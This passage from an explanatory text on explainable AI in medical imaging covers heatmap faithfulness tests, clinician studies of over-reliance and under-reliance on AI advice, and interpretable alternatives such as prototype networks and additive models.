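A test of faithfulness has to involve the network instead of a radiologist. In a deletion test, a program removes the patches the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when the program removes patches at random. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first.

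A CNN needs a number for every pixel, so "removing" a patch means replacing it with other values. A black square in the middle of a breast scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of the square rather than the missing tissue. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much this matters, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Transformers allow attention masking, a cleaner kind of removal that stops the network from using a patch at all. The figures below summarise the confidence that remained as patches were removed, so lower is better.

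| How patches were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Replaced with white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Replaced with the scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM seems hardly better than chance when black squares replace the deleted patches, but far better than chance when attention masking is used instead. This choice also changes whether Grad-CAM or gradient attention rollout, a method designed for transformers, scores higher, though the differences between them are too small to mean much. A manufacturer that reports a good deletion score should therefore say what it put in place of the deleted patches. The MRI network was only 57% accurate at sorting scans into three classes, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better networks,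 but the problem of choosing a replacement will remain.

Hooker and colleagues, whose work Poolpol and colleagues review, retrained the network on images with the highlighted areas removed, so that the blank patches would no longer be unfamiliar to it. Several heatmap methods then did about as well as a random ranking. But retraining produces a different network, which may have learned to use whatever is left in the images.

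Some evidence is more favourable to heatmaps. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether a heatmap overlapped with the abnormality more than with misplaced boxes, matched radiologists' outlines, and highlighted patches that changed the output when covered. Ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, included for comparison, passed all three tests, while every medical vision-language model (a type that answers questions about images in words) failed at least one.

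### Can a map warn of a mistake?

Heatmaps can agree with radiologists on average and still not help with a particular patient. Radiologists would most like a map to show when the network's score is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps do this on 303,768 decisions per network, using X-rays from NIH, the source of the training images, and from hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. For every positive result, they measured how concentrated the map was on the chest rather than on the corners and borders. They then calculated the probability that a correct positive would have a map more concentrated on the chest than a false positive would, where 0.5 means the map gave no information. For comparison, they did the same with the network's confidence, measured by how far the score was above the cut-off.

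| Source of the X-rays | Network's confidence | Map's concentration on the chest |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 |

With DenseNet-121, the heatmaps gave no useful warning of errors at NIH or Stanford. They did better in Hanoi, but the confidence score alone was still a better guide. A formula fitted at NIH to combine confidence with map concentration counted a concentrated map as a slight sign of error. In Hanoi, a concentrated map suggested a correct prediction, so adding the maps made the formula worse there.

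False positives have plausible maps because a network produces a confident false alarm when it finds strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence is usually in the chest, just as it is for a true positive. The study tested only whether the maps were concentrated, and a map concentrated on the wrong part of the chest still counted. No radiologists read the maps, so the study doesn't show how they would have used them. But it does weaken the case for trusting a positive result because the lungs are highlighted.

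### Explanations that make predictions

Schirris and colleagues propose a stricter standard, in which an explanation is a description in words of what a network does, from which a person can predict its output on new images. "It detects drains" is an explanation in this sense, though it may turn out to be false, because it predicts that the score will fall when the drain is gone.

They applied this to a network that predicts the risk from colorectal cancer using microscope images of tissue. Earlier analyses suggested that aggressive tumour tissue and tumour growing into fat raised the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lowered it. The researchers moved a window across the tissue in small steps, so that one feature at a time came into view, and watched the score. As predicted, it rose when fat cells mixed with tumour cells appeared. But it also rose when healthy glands appeared,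 and in one place when immune cells did. The accepted explanation was therefore at least incomplete. (Moving the window also pushes other tissue out of view, so these experiments are less controlled than adding ink to a photograph.)

Schirris and colleagues then scored rival explanations. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, an explanation and a description of each of 132 patches of tissue, and asked it to predict whether the network's score was high or low. The detailed explanation and a one-line version that mentioned only tumour cells and immune cells both achieved an AUC of 0.62. The one-line version with the effects reversed got 0.38, and an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels got 0.55. The method can therefore distinguish a reasonable explanation from a backward one, but not yet a detailed one from a crude one. GPT-4o may also have misread some of the tissue.

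Counterfactual images apply the same idea to a single patient. A program changes the image until the network's output changes, and the difference between the two versions is the explanation. The edited X-rays that exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 networks were counterfactuals. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) describes making such images with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. To preserve the rest of the anatomy, training also requires that an image converted from ill to healthy and back match the original.

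Comparing the network's scores for an original image and an altered one assumes that the altered image is realistic and that only the relevant feature has changed. If the program removes a lung mass and also shrinks the heart, nobody can tell which change lowered the score. A generator that has learned to make ill patients look healthy shows how the two groups differ in the data, including differences that the diagnostic network ignores. Developers have to run the diagnostic network on the altered images to find out which changes affect its score.

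Concept-based explanations replace pixels with ideas that a doctor would recognise. The best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), needs a set of images that show the concept, such as a chest drain, and a set that do not. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, which yields a direction v that stands for "more drain". The program then calculates how the score changes along that direction:

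∇z · v

In the small network above, the score rises by 2 for each unit added to the average of map 1 and falls by 1 for each unit added to the average of map 2. If the drain direction is (0.8, 0.6), moving one unit in that direction changes the score by 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, so more drain means a higher score. TCAV reports the share of a class's images for which this change is positive.

The method assumes that the layer represents the concept as a single direction and that the example images differ only in that concept. If the patients with drains are also sicker, v may partly represent severe illness. Someone must also think of drains first and collect the examples, as Cedro and Chlebus note when explaining why they left concept-based methods out of their comparison. A heatmap, by contrast, can draw attention to something nobody was looking for.

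### Training a network to produce better maps

Developers can also make the heatmap part of the training. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained DenseNet-121 networks on chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = classification loss + α × (share of the map's brightest half that lies outside the boxes)

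Here α sets the penalty's strength. In the plotted example, for fluid around the lungs, peak accuracy fell by about 1% and the maps became more focused. Across seven diseases, increasing α from 0.25 to 1 put more of the total brightness inside the boxes, but the maps missed more of the boxes altogether.

Faruqui and Dubey describe the new maps as more faithful, but they measured how well the maps agreed with the boxes, which is a test of plausibility. The penalty acts on the map, so the network may satisfy it while still using a shortcut. Values in the last layer also depend on pixels outside their own squares, so a network could in principle carry information about a corner token into the box and use it there. To rule this out, the researchers would have to test the networks on images where the shortcut would lead to the wrong diagnosis. The penalty also requires boxes drawn by radiologists,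 which most large X-ray collections lack.

### The case for imperfect maps

Defenders of heatmaps can accept most of these results and still argue that the maps help developers notice when a network relies on something absurd, even if some maps are wrong. In a well-known example that Murtaza recounts, an explanation method revealed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Cedro and Chlebus likewise recommend checking maps alongside accuracy, because their pneumothorax networks would have looked acceptable if judged by accuracy alone.

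The argument works because developers can look at many images. Suppose a network relies on drains, but its maps reveal this in only one X-ray out of five. A developer who examines 20 maps has a 99% chance of seeing at least one that highlights a drain (1 − 0.8^20), if the maps fail independently. A radiologist with one patient has a 20% chance. In *PulmoX-Net*, a study of a chest X-ray network, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from correct classifications and saw signs of attention to image artefacts in nine. Those nine are enough to justify an investigation, even if the other 91 look fine.

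Heatmaps that show no shortcut are much weaker evidence. They can expose a shortcut that occupies a particular spot, such as a token, a drain or a patch of snow, but they are poorly suited to cues spread over the whole image, such as the sharpness and contrast that distinguished COVID-19 images in one public dataset. They also did not reveal how networks recognise a patient's race. When a map highlights something suspicious, developers still need an experiment to confirm that the network uses it, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the markers between X-rays.

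## Do explanations help people decide better?

Tests of the network and its heatmaps cannot show whether explanations improve decisions, because a radiologist can misread a faithful heatmap or benefit from an unfaithful one that happens to point at the tumour. To find out, researchers have to give explanations to clinicians and count their mistakes.

### How to test an explanation

In the most informative design, the same readers judge the same images three times: alone, with a network's prediction, and with the prediction plus an explanation. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the prediction, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the explanation. A study that compares only the first and third conditions cannot separate the two effects.

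Some of the network's advice also has to be wrong. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans, and the network is right about 80 of them. An explanation makes the doctor more willing to follow the network, whether or not the network's answer is right.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice, of 80 scans | 72 | 76 |
| Rejects wrong advice, of 20 scans | 14 | 10 |
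| Correct decisions, of 100 | 86 | 86 |

The explanation halves under-reliance, from eight scans to four, but raises over-reliance from six to ten. In a study that used only the 80 scans with correct advice, accuracy would have risen from 90% to 95%. The explanation's effect also depends on the network's accuracy. If the network were right about 95 scans and the doctor followed correct and wrong advice at the rates above, the explanation would raise the number of correct decisions from 89 to about 93. If the network were right about only 60, the explanation would lower the number from 82 to 77.

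In studies of explanations, researchers can take the advice from a real network or write it themselves. Writing it lets them choose when it is wrong, but explanations prepared by people, like those in Baskerville and colleagues' lung cancer study, may be clearer than a real network's.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used all three conditions and a real network. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart. In this study they judged by eye, which they aren't trained to do, so their errors were much larger than in ordinary practice.

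The network gave a two-week range, such as 18–20 weeks. It compared parts of the image with parts of its training images, so the explanation showed the matching regions side by side.

| Who made the estimate | Average error, in days |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 |
| Clinicians with the prediction | 15.7 |
| Clinicians with the prediction and explanation | 14.3 |
| Network alone | 9.4 |

The prediction reduced the clinicians' error by a third. Their error fell by a further 1.4 days with the explanation, but this change was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a useful benefit. Their individual results are compatible with an average effect between an improvement of about 4.5 days and a loss of 1.7 days. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of the 1.4-day reduction.

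The effect varied widely between clinicians. With explanations, six made smaller errors, by up to 7.1 days, and four made larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. One who improved said that seeing the relevant area had increased their trust and understanding. Another, whose error rose by 4.4 days, lost interest in the network after seeing its explanations and stopped looking at its predictions. A third wanted only proof that the algorithm was accurate. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be those who improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would improve.

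To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues calculated how far each clinician moved towards the network's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − network's estimate)

A clinician who first says 30 weeks, sees a prediction of 26 and settles on 27 has moved three quarters of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, which was not a significant change.

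Following the network more helps only when it is more accurate than the clinician. The researchers therefore counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved towards a network estimate that was more accurate than their own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was less accurate. By this measure, 65.8% of decisions were appropriate without explanations and 69.2% with them, but this difference was again not significant. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

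This definition is based on the direction in which a clinician changes an estimate, regardless of whether the new estimate is more accurate. Suppose the true age is 28 weeks, the clinician first estimates 29 and the network estimates 26.5. If the clinician then settles on 28, the answer is exactly right, but it counts as over-reliance because the network's estimate was less accurate than the clinician's first one.

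In this study, explanations did not make clinicians less hesitant, though they are supposed to. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though neither change was significant. Over the whole study, the clinicians' average comfort with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5. They may have been reacting to the network's mistakes as much as to its explanations.

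### Rejecting correct advice

The teleradiologists surveyed about their haemorrhage software rarely trusted it over their own first impression. An experiment on the same task suggests that such caution can lead to worse decisions. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports on 125 people from ten countries who looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. In separate sessions, each participant read every scan without advice, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The order was random, so practice could not favour the annotations as it could in the ultrasound study.

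The Lancet Digital Health published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices (trainees and doctors from other specialties), and that the advice was right in 80% of cases. It is unclear whether a real network supplied the advice.

Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and was associated with high uncertainty. Annotations made such rejections less common and improved both performance and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This is the best experimental evidence that an explanation can overcome unhelpful reluctance.

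The size of the benefit is harder to state. Yesil reports that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as with no advice. With such advice, a reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time. But this comparison does not show how much the annotations added, because it includes the effect of the prediction itself and leaves out the cases where the advice was wrong.

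The mix of cases may also explain part of the result. The advice was right for 40 scans and wrong for ten, so participants had four times as many chances to under-rely on it as to over-rely. Most hospitals would want a more accurate network, which would create even more chances for harm from under-reliance. A network that had lost accuracy at a new site would create more chances to over-rely and fewer to under-rely.

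An earlier chest X-ray experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, analysed six cases with correct advice. It involved 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the non-radiologists may benefit most. The radiologists had little room to improve because they were already right about most cases. Because the analysis covered only correct advice, it could not show whether the annotations would also have made wrong advice more convincing.

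### Accepting wrong advice

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured whether explanations help people decide better. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. The AI predictions came from a real vision transformer, but the researchers chose the photographs so that ten predictions were right and two were wrong for every participant.

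Each participant saw one of four kinds of advice: the network's prediction and confidence alone, or both with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations to support whatever the network had predicted. Accuracy rose from 69.7% without advice to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of advice.

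| Kind of advice | All photographs | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of explanation that helped more when the network was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations helped most overall because most of the predictions were correct. If only half had been correct and people had reacted the same way, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points and predictions alone by 3.0. The overall differences between the four kinds were not significant, but written explanations did significantly more harm than predictions alone when the network was wrong.

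In one case the network mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma. The written explanation cited a mismatch between the two halves of the mole, a recognised warning sign of melanoma that was only ambiguously present. A person without medical training could not easily tell that this was a weak argument. A different model had written the explanation afterwards, so it did not show why the network had made the mistake.

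Xu and colleagues then gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list to choose from. A CNN, DenseNet-121, supplied predictions that were right about 79% of the time. Without advice, the physicians' first answer was right in 11.5% of cases. Advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanation (17.7), although the difference was not significant.

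Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while other people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, and medical students doing the same task relied on the network more than the physicians did. But the physicians were right in only 11.5% of cases on their own, so wrong predictions could not have lowered their accuracy much.

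One measure of deference has the same problem. The researchers classed participants as deferential if all their correct answers were on images that the network also got right. A physician who ignored the network but was right only 11.5% of the time would miss both of any two given images 78% of the time, and so could easily end up in this group. The definition may therefore partly explain the finding that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with.

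Written explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows which diagnoses are likely to be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague, even if the diagnoses are no more accurate.

Clinicians were easier to mislead in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), summarised in *From model failure to system harm*. A systematically biased model lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. The researchers had introduced the bias on purpose, so the study directly tested whether clinicians notice a shortcut when an explanation reveals it.

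*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so poor heatmap software cannot be the reason. In another experiment, which used eye tracking, physicians paid no more attention to heatmaps when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

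People can rely too much on software even when it gives no output to explain. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* notes that radiologists using older computer-aided detection software for mammograms were more likely to miss an abnormality if the software had also missed it. Explaining the areas the software marked could not have helped with an area it left unmarked.

### What 51 studies add up to

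The review by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The studies involved 861 clinicians, with a median of ten per study. For each outcome, the table shows the results of the studies that measured it directly.

| Effect of explanations on | Studies | Positive | Mixed | None | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
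| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The count of 23 positive results for decisions overstates what explanations contribute, because it includes comparisons with people working without any AI. In one of the 23, neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap's extra 0.8 points were not significant. Small studies with positive results may also be easier to publish than small studies with none.

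Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias, partly on the number of clinicians who took part. Most of the eight mainly report how useful, clear or trustworthy people found the explanations. For three, the review describes what happened to clinicians' diagnoses:

- The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under all three conditions, with the result above. When the heatmap led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.
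- In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour. Their accuracy was lower with the detailed versions than with the simplest one.
- In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients during their normal work. They did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate.

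None of the three studies found that explanations improved diagnoses more than the prediction alone. The emergency department study matters most for deployers, because it shows that physicians relied too little on the system in real use and that a heatmap did not reduce the problem. It does not show why they ignored the system. They may have settled on a diagnosis from other tests before they looked at its output.

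All three used heatmaps or similar maps, as did most of the 51 studies. Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that show similar cases, altered images or arguments for and against a diagnosis, because these require clinicians to compare alternatives. In a study with 16 clinicians, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another study, with ten clinicians, arguments for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and helped clinicians judge when to trust the system.

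The largest study favouring examples over heatmaps randomly assigned 118 people to see altered images or one of two kinds of heatmap. Those who saw altered images reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and an explanation they preferred would not necessarily help a radiologist. Nicolson and colleagues also explained predictions with examples and found no significant gain. The evidence for examples over heatmaps is therefore still weak, even if the evidence for heatmaps is weaker.

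Self-reports are a particular problem in this field. In one of the eight better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI system's outputs. High scores for understanding and trust in the other studies may partly reflect the same mistake. A clinician who misunderstands a wrong prediction but trusts it more is worse off than before.

### Why the results differ

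An explanation is most likely to help if checking it takes less work than doing the task. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the decision, but not when they were equally complex. People also followed wrong advice less often when they earned money for correct answers, which suggests they had been saving effort.

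This would account for much of the difference between the head scans and the ultrasound images. A head CT has many slices, and a radiologist can check a marked spot for blood much faster than they can search every slice. But comparing two patches of fetal skull is no easier than estimating the age from the whole image, and the patches often seemed unrelated to the clinicians who had to compare them. Written explanations of skin photographs are easy to read but hard for a layperson to check, which makes them persuasive whether they are right or wrong.

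Combining text explanations with heatmaps may help. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text, heatmaps and the two combined in a study of 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays. Text alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it. The outcome also depended on whether correct explanations accompanied correct advice, because explanations mislead most when they are good but the advice is wrong.

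The format of a text explanation also affects decisions. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied radiologists who received advice from a language model rather than a CNN. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is surprising because doctors use such lists every day, but the familiar format may have made the suggestions seem more reliable than they were.

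People who already get most cases right, like the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, have little to gain from an explanation. Novices have more to gain but fewer ways to notice a mistake. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* notes that less experienced clinicians are generally more prone to over-reliance, but it also cites work by Tschandl and colleagues in which wrong advice misled experienced clinicians.

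One popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see any advice, much as the German screening study did by delaying its alerts. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a larger share of people generally deferred to the network when they saw its advice first, though the increase was not significant among the public. Among physicians, the increase was largest for those given written explanations, at 19 percentage points. But the order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group.

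A 2026 experiment on matching face photographs, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had a similar outcome. Delaying or withholding the AI's advice could reduce over-reliance, but people then rejected more correct advice or never saw it, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on which does more harm, following wrong advice or missing correct advice. In a screening programme where a second radiologist reads every scan, someone may still review a correct alert that the first reader rejected, but a doctor working alone at night may be the only person who could have acted on it.

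## Can a simpler, readable model do the same work?

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight, adds the results and applies a sigmoid. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on real patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that they considered the networks too risky because nobody could read them.

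### The asthma rule

The warning came from a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

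Ordinary testing would not have exposed this problem. Intensive care had protected the asthma patients in the test set too, so giving them low scores would have improved a network's AUC. Even external validation would have missed it if the other hospitals also sent such patients to intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern from the same data. They could have removed the asthma variable, for example, but they did not know what else might need fixing. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and a network had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

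Later work suggests they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each variable, to data from 14,199 of the patients. A patient's score is the sum of the points from each curve, plus a few extra terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer. One extra point multiplies the odds of death by 2.7, which raises a risk of 10% to 23%. The model gave negative points for asthma. It also gave them for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers in the 1990s had not noticed. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too.

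The readable model was also at least as accurate as the others on this task. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it was almost as accurate as the best model.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

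The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, so they were roughly level with the additive model. But the additive model worked from a table of 46 variables, not from X-rays. The variables included fluid around the lungs and a collapsed lobe, and somebody had already found these on the X-ray and entered them.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that always matched the original model could replace it, but if the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, a user cannot tell which cases it gets wrong.

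An explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In the data, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation that uses race could match the outputs of a model that doesn't. A defendant would then hear that race had determined the score when it had not.

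London objected to readable models on the grounds that they lead to missed diagnoses. Rudin replies that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

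Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to think an accurate readable model may exist. When data are limited, many different models often perform almost equally well, and the larger this group is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. Developers still have to find that model, which can take a lot of computing and expert time. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require sellers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

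Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for what she calls "structured data with meaningful features", such as the table of pneumonia patients. A short list of rules about pixels would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, she accepts that deep learning brings large gains, and claims only that developers can make some parts of a network readable without losing accuracy.

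### One decision of a prototype network

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, tried to do this with a network called ProtoPNet. It classifies an image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are parts of training images. The version for birds has ten prototypes for each of 200 species and works as follows:

1. An ordinary CNN turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of 128 to 512 activations at each position.
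2. The network calculates the squared distance d² between each list and each prototype, which is also stored as a list of activations.
3. It converts the distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity in the grid.
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights, adds them up for each species and applies softmax.

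Training pulls the activations for each species towards its own prototypes and away from those of other species. It also replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of that species, so the program can show users what it compared.

In one example, the network classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head, and its wing has a similarity of 4.392 to a prototype of the wing. If both weights are 1, these two matches add 10.891 to the woodpecker score. The network adds the other eight matches, scores every other species in the same way, and correctly chooses the woodpecker.

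In another example, the network compares a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow with prototypes from two similar species. The best match with the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954, and the best match with the head of a Brewer's sparrow scores 1.447. By the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. If the network had only these two prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, it would give the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of 92%.

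Chen and colleagues compared the accuracy of prototype networks with that of the ordinary CNNs on which they were based.

| Underlying CNN | Ordinary network | Prototype network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. The best prototype network was about two points less accurate than the best ordinary network. Three prototype networks combined reached 84.8% accuracy, but combining ordinary networks usually improves accuracy too, and a user would have up to 6,000 prototypes to look through.

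The loss of accuracy can also be small in medicine. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) gives an accuracy of 87.27% for the variant Gen-ProtoPNet and 88.54% for its baseline. Rudin's claim about images therefore holds approximately, as long as "readable" means people can follow the comparison with the prototypes.

### What the prototypes leave unexplained

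A birdwatcher can see that two patches both show heads, but not why the distance between them is 0.02 instead of 0.31, because that distance depends on activations from an ordinary CNN with millions of parameters. Two patches that look alike to a person may be far apart for the network, and two that look different may be close. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) warns that noise and JPEG compression can distort the similarity scores. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a method for explaining the prototypes themselves, which suggests that showing the patch is not enough.

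Prototypes can also be shortcuts. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prototypes in medical imaging, mentions text markers on X-rays, image edges and coloured patches on skin. The design helps here because a developer can look through the prototypes and set the weight of a suspicious one to zero, much as the pneumonia researchers could change the weight for asthma. But a prototype that appears to show the edge of a collapsed lung may still respond partly to a chest drain just outside the patch, and removing the drain's own prototype would not change that. A Grad-CAM map can mislead in the same way.

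### Named findings instead of patches

A concept bottleneck model replaces the patches with findings that people have named. A CNN first gives each finding a score, and a simple formula then uses only these scores. Suppose a network calculates the score for pneumonia as

z = 3 × consolidation + 1 × fluid − 2

If consolidation scores 0.9 and fluid 0.2, z is 0.9 and the output is 0.71. A radiologist may see that the supposed consolidation is only a fold of skin. Changing the consolidation score to 0 lowers z to −1.8 and the output to 0.14. The radiologist can correct one term and keep the rest, as a doctor can with CURB-65.

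The CNN that scores consolidation is as opaque as before. If consolidation was more common on portable X-rays in the training data, the score may partly reflect the type of machine, and the formula would not reveal this. Developers also need training images labeled for every finding on their list, and the formula cannot properly account for a sign of disease that is missing from that list.

Developers can also look for named findings after training. The European Society of Radiology's *Taking artificial intelligence out of the black box* describes a CNN for liver tumours whose developers analysed its inner layers to infer which radiological features it had used, and where. This avoids retraining, but the CNN does not have to compute its diagnosis from the named features, so this post-hoc explanation may not reflect how it reached that diagnosis.

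### AsymMirai

Developers can also build a simpler model to approximate an accurate network, as Cowley and colleagues did for brain cells. Mirai is a deep learning model that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within one to five years. In *AsymMirai* (2024), Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, again including Rudin, tested whether Mirai's predictions depended on differences between the left and right breast. They kept the first part of Mirai and replaced the rest with a measure of asymmetry.

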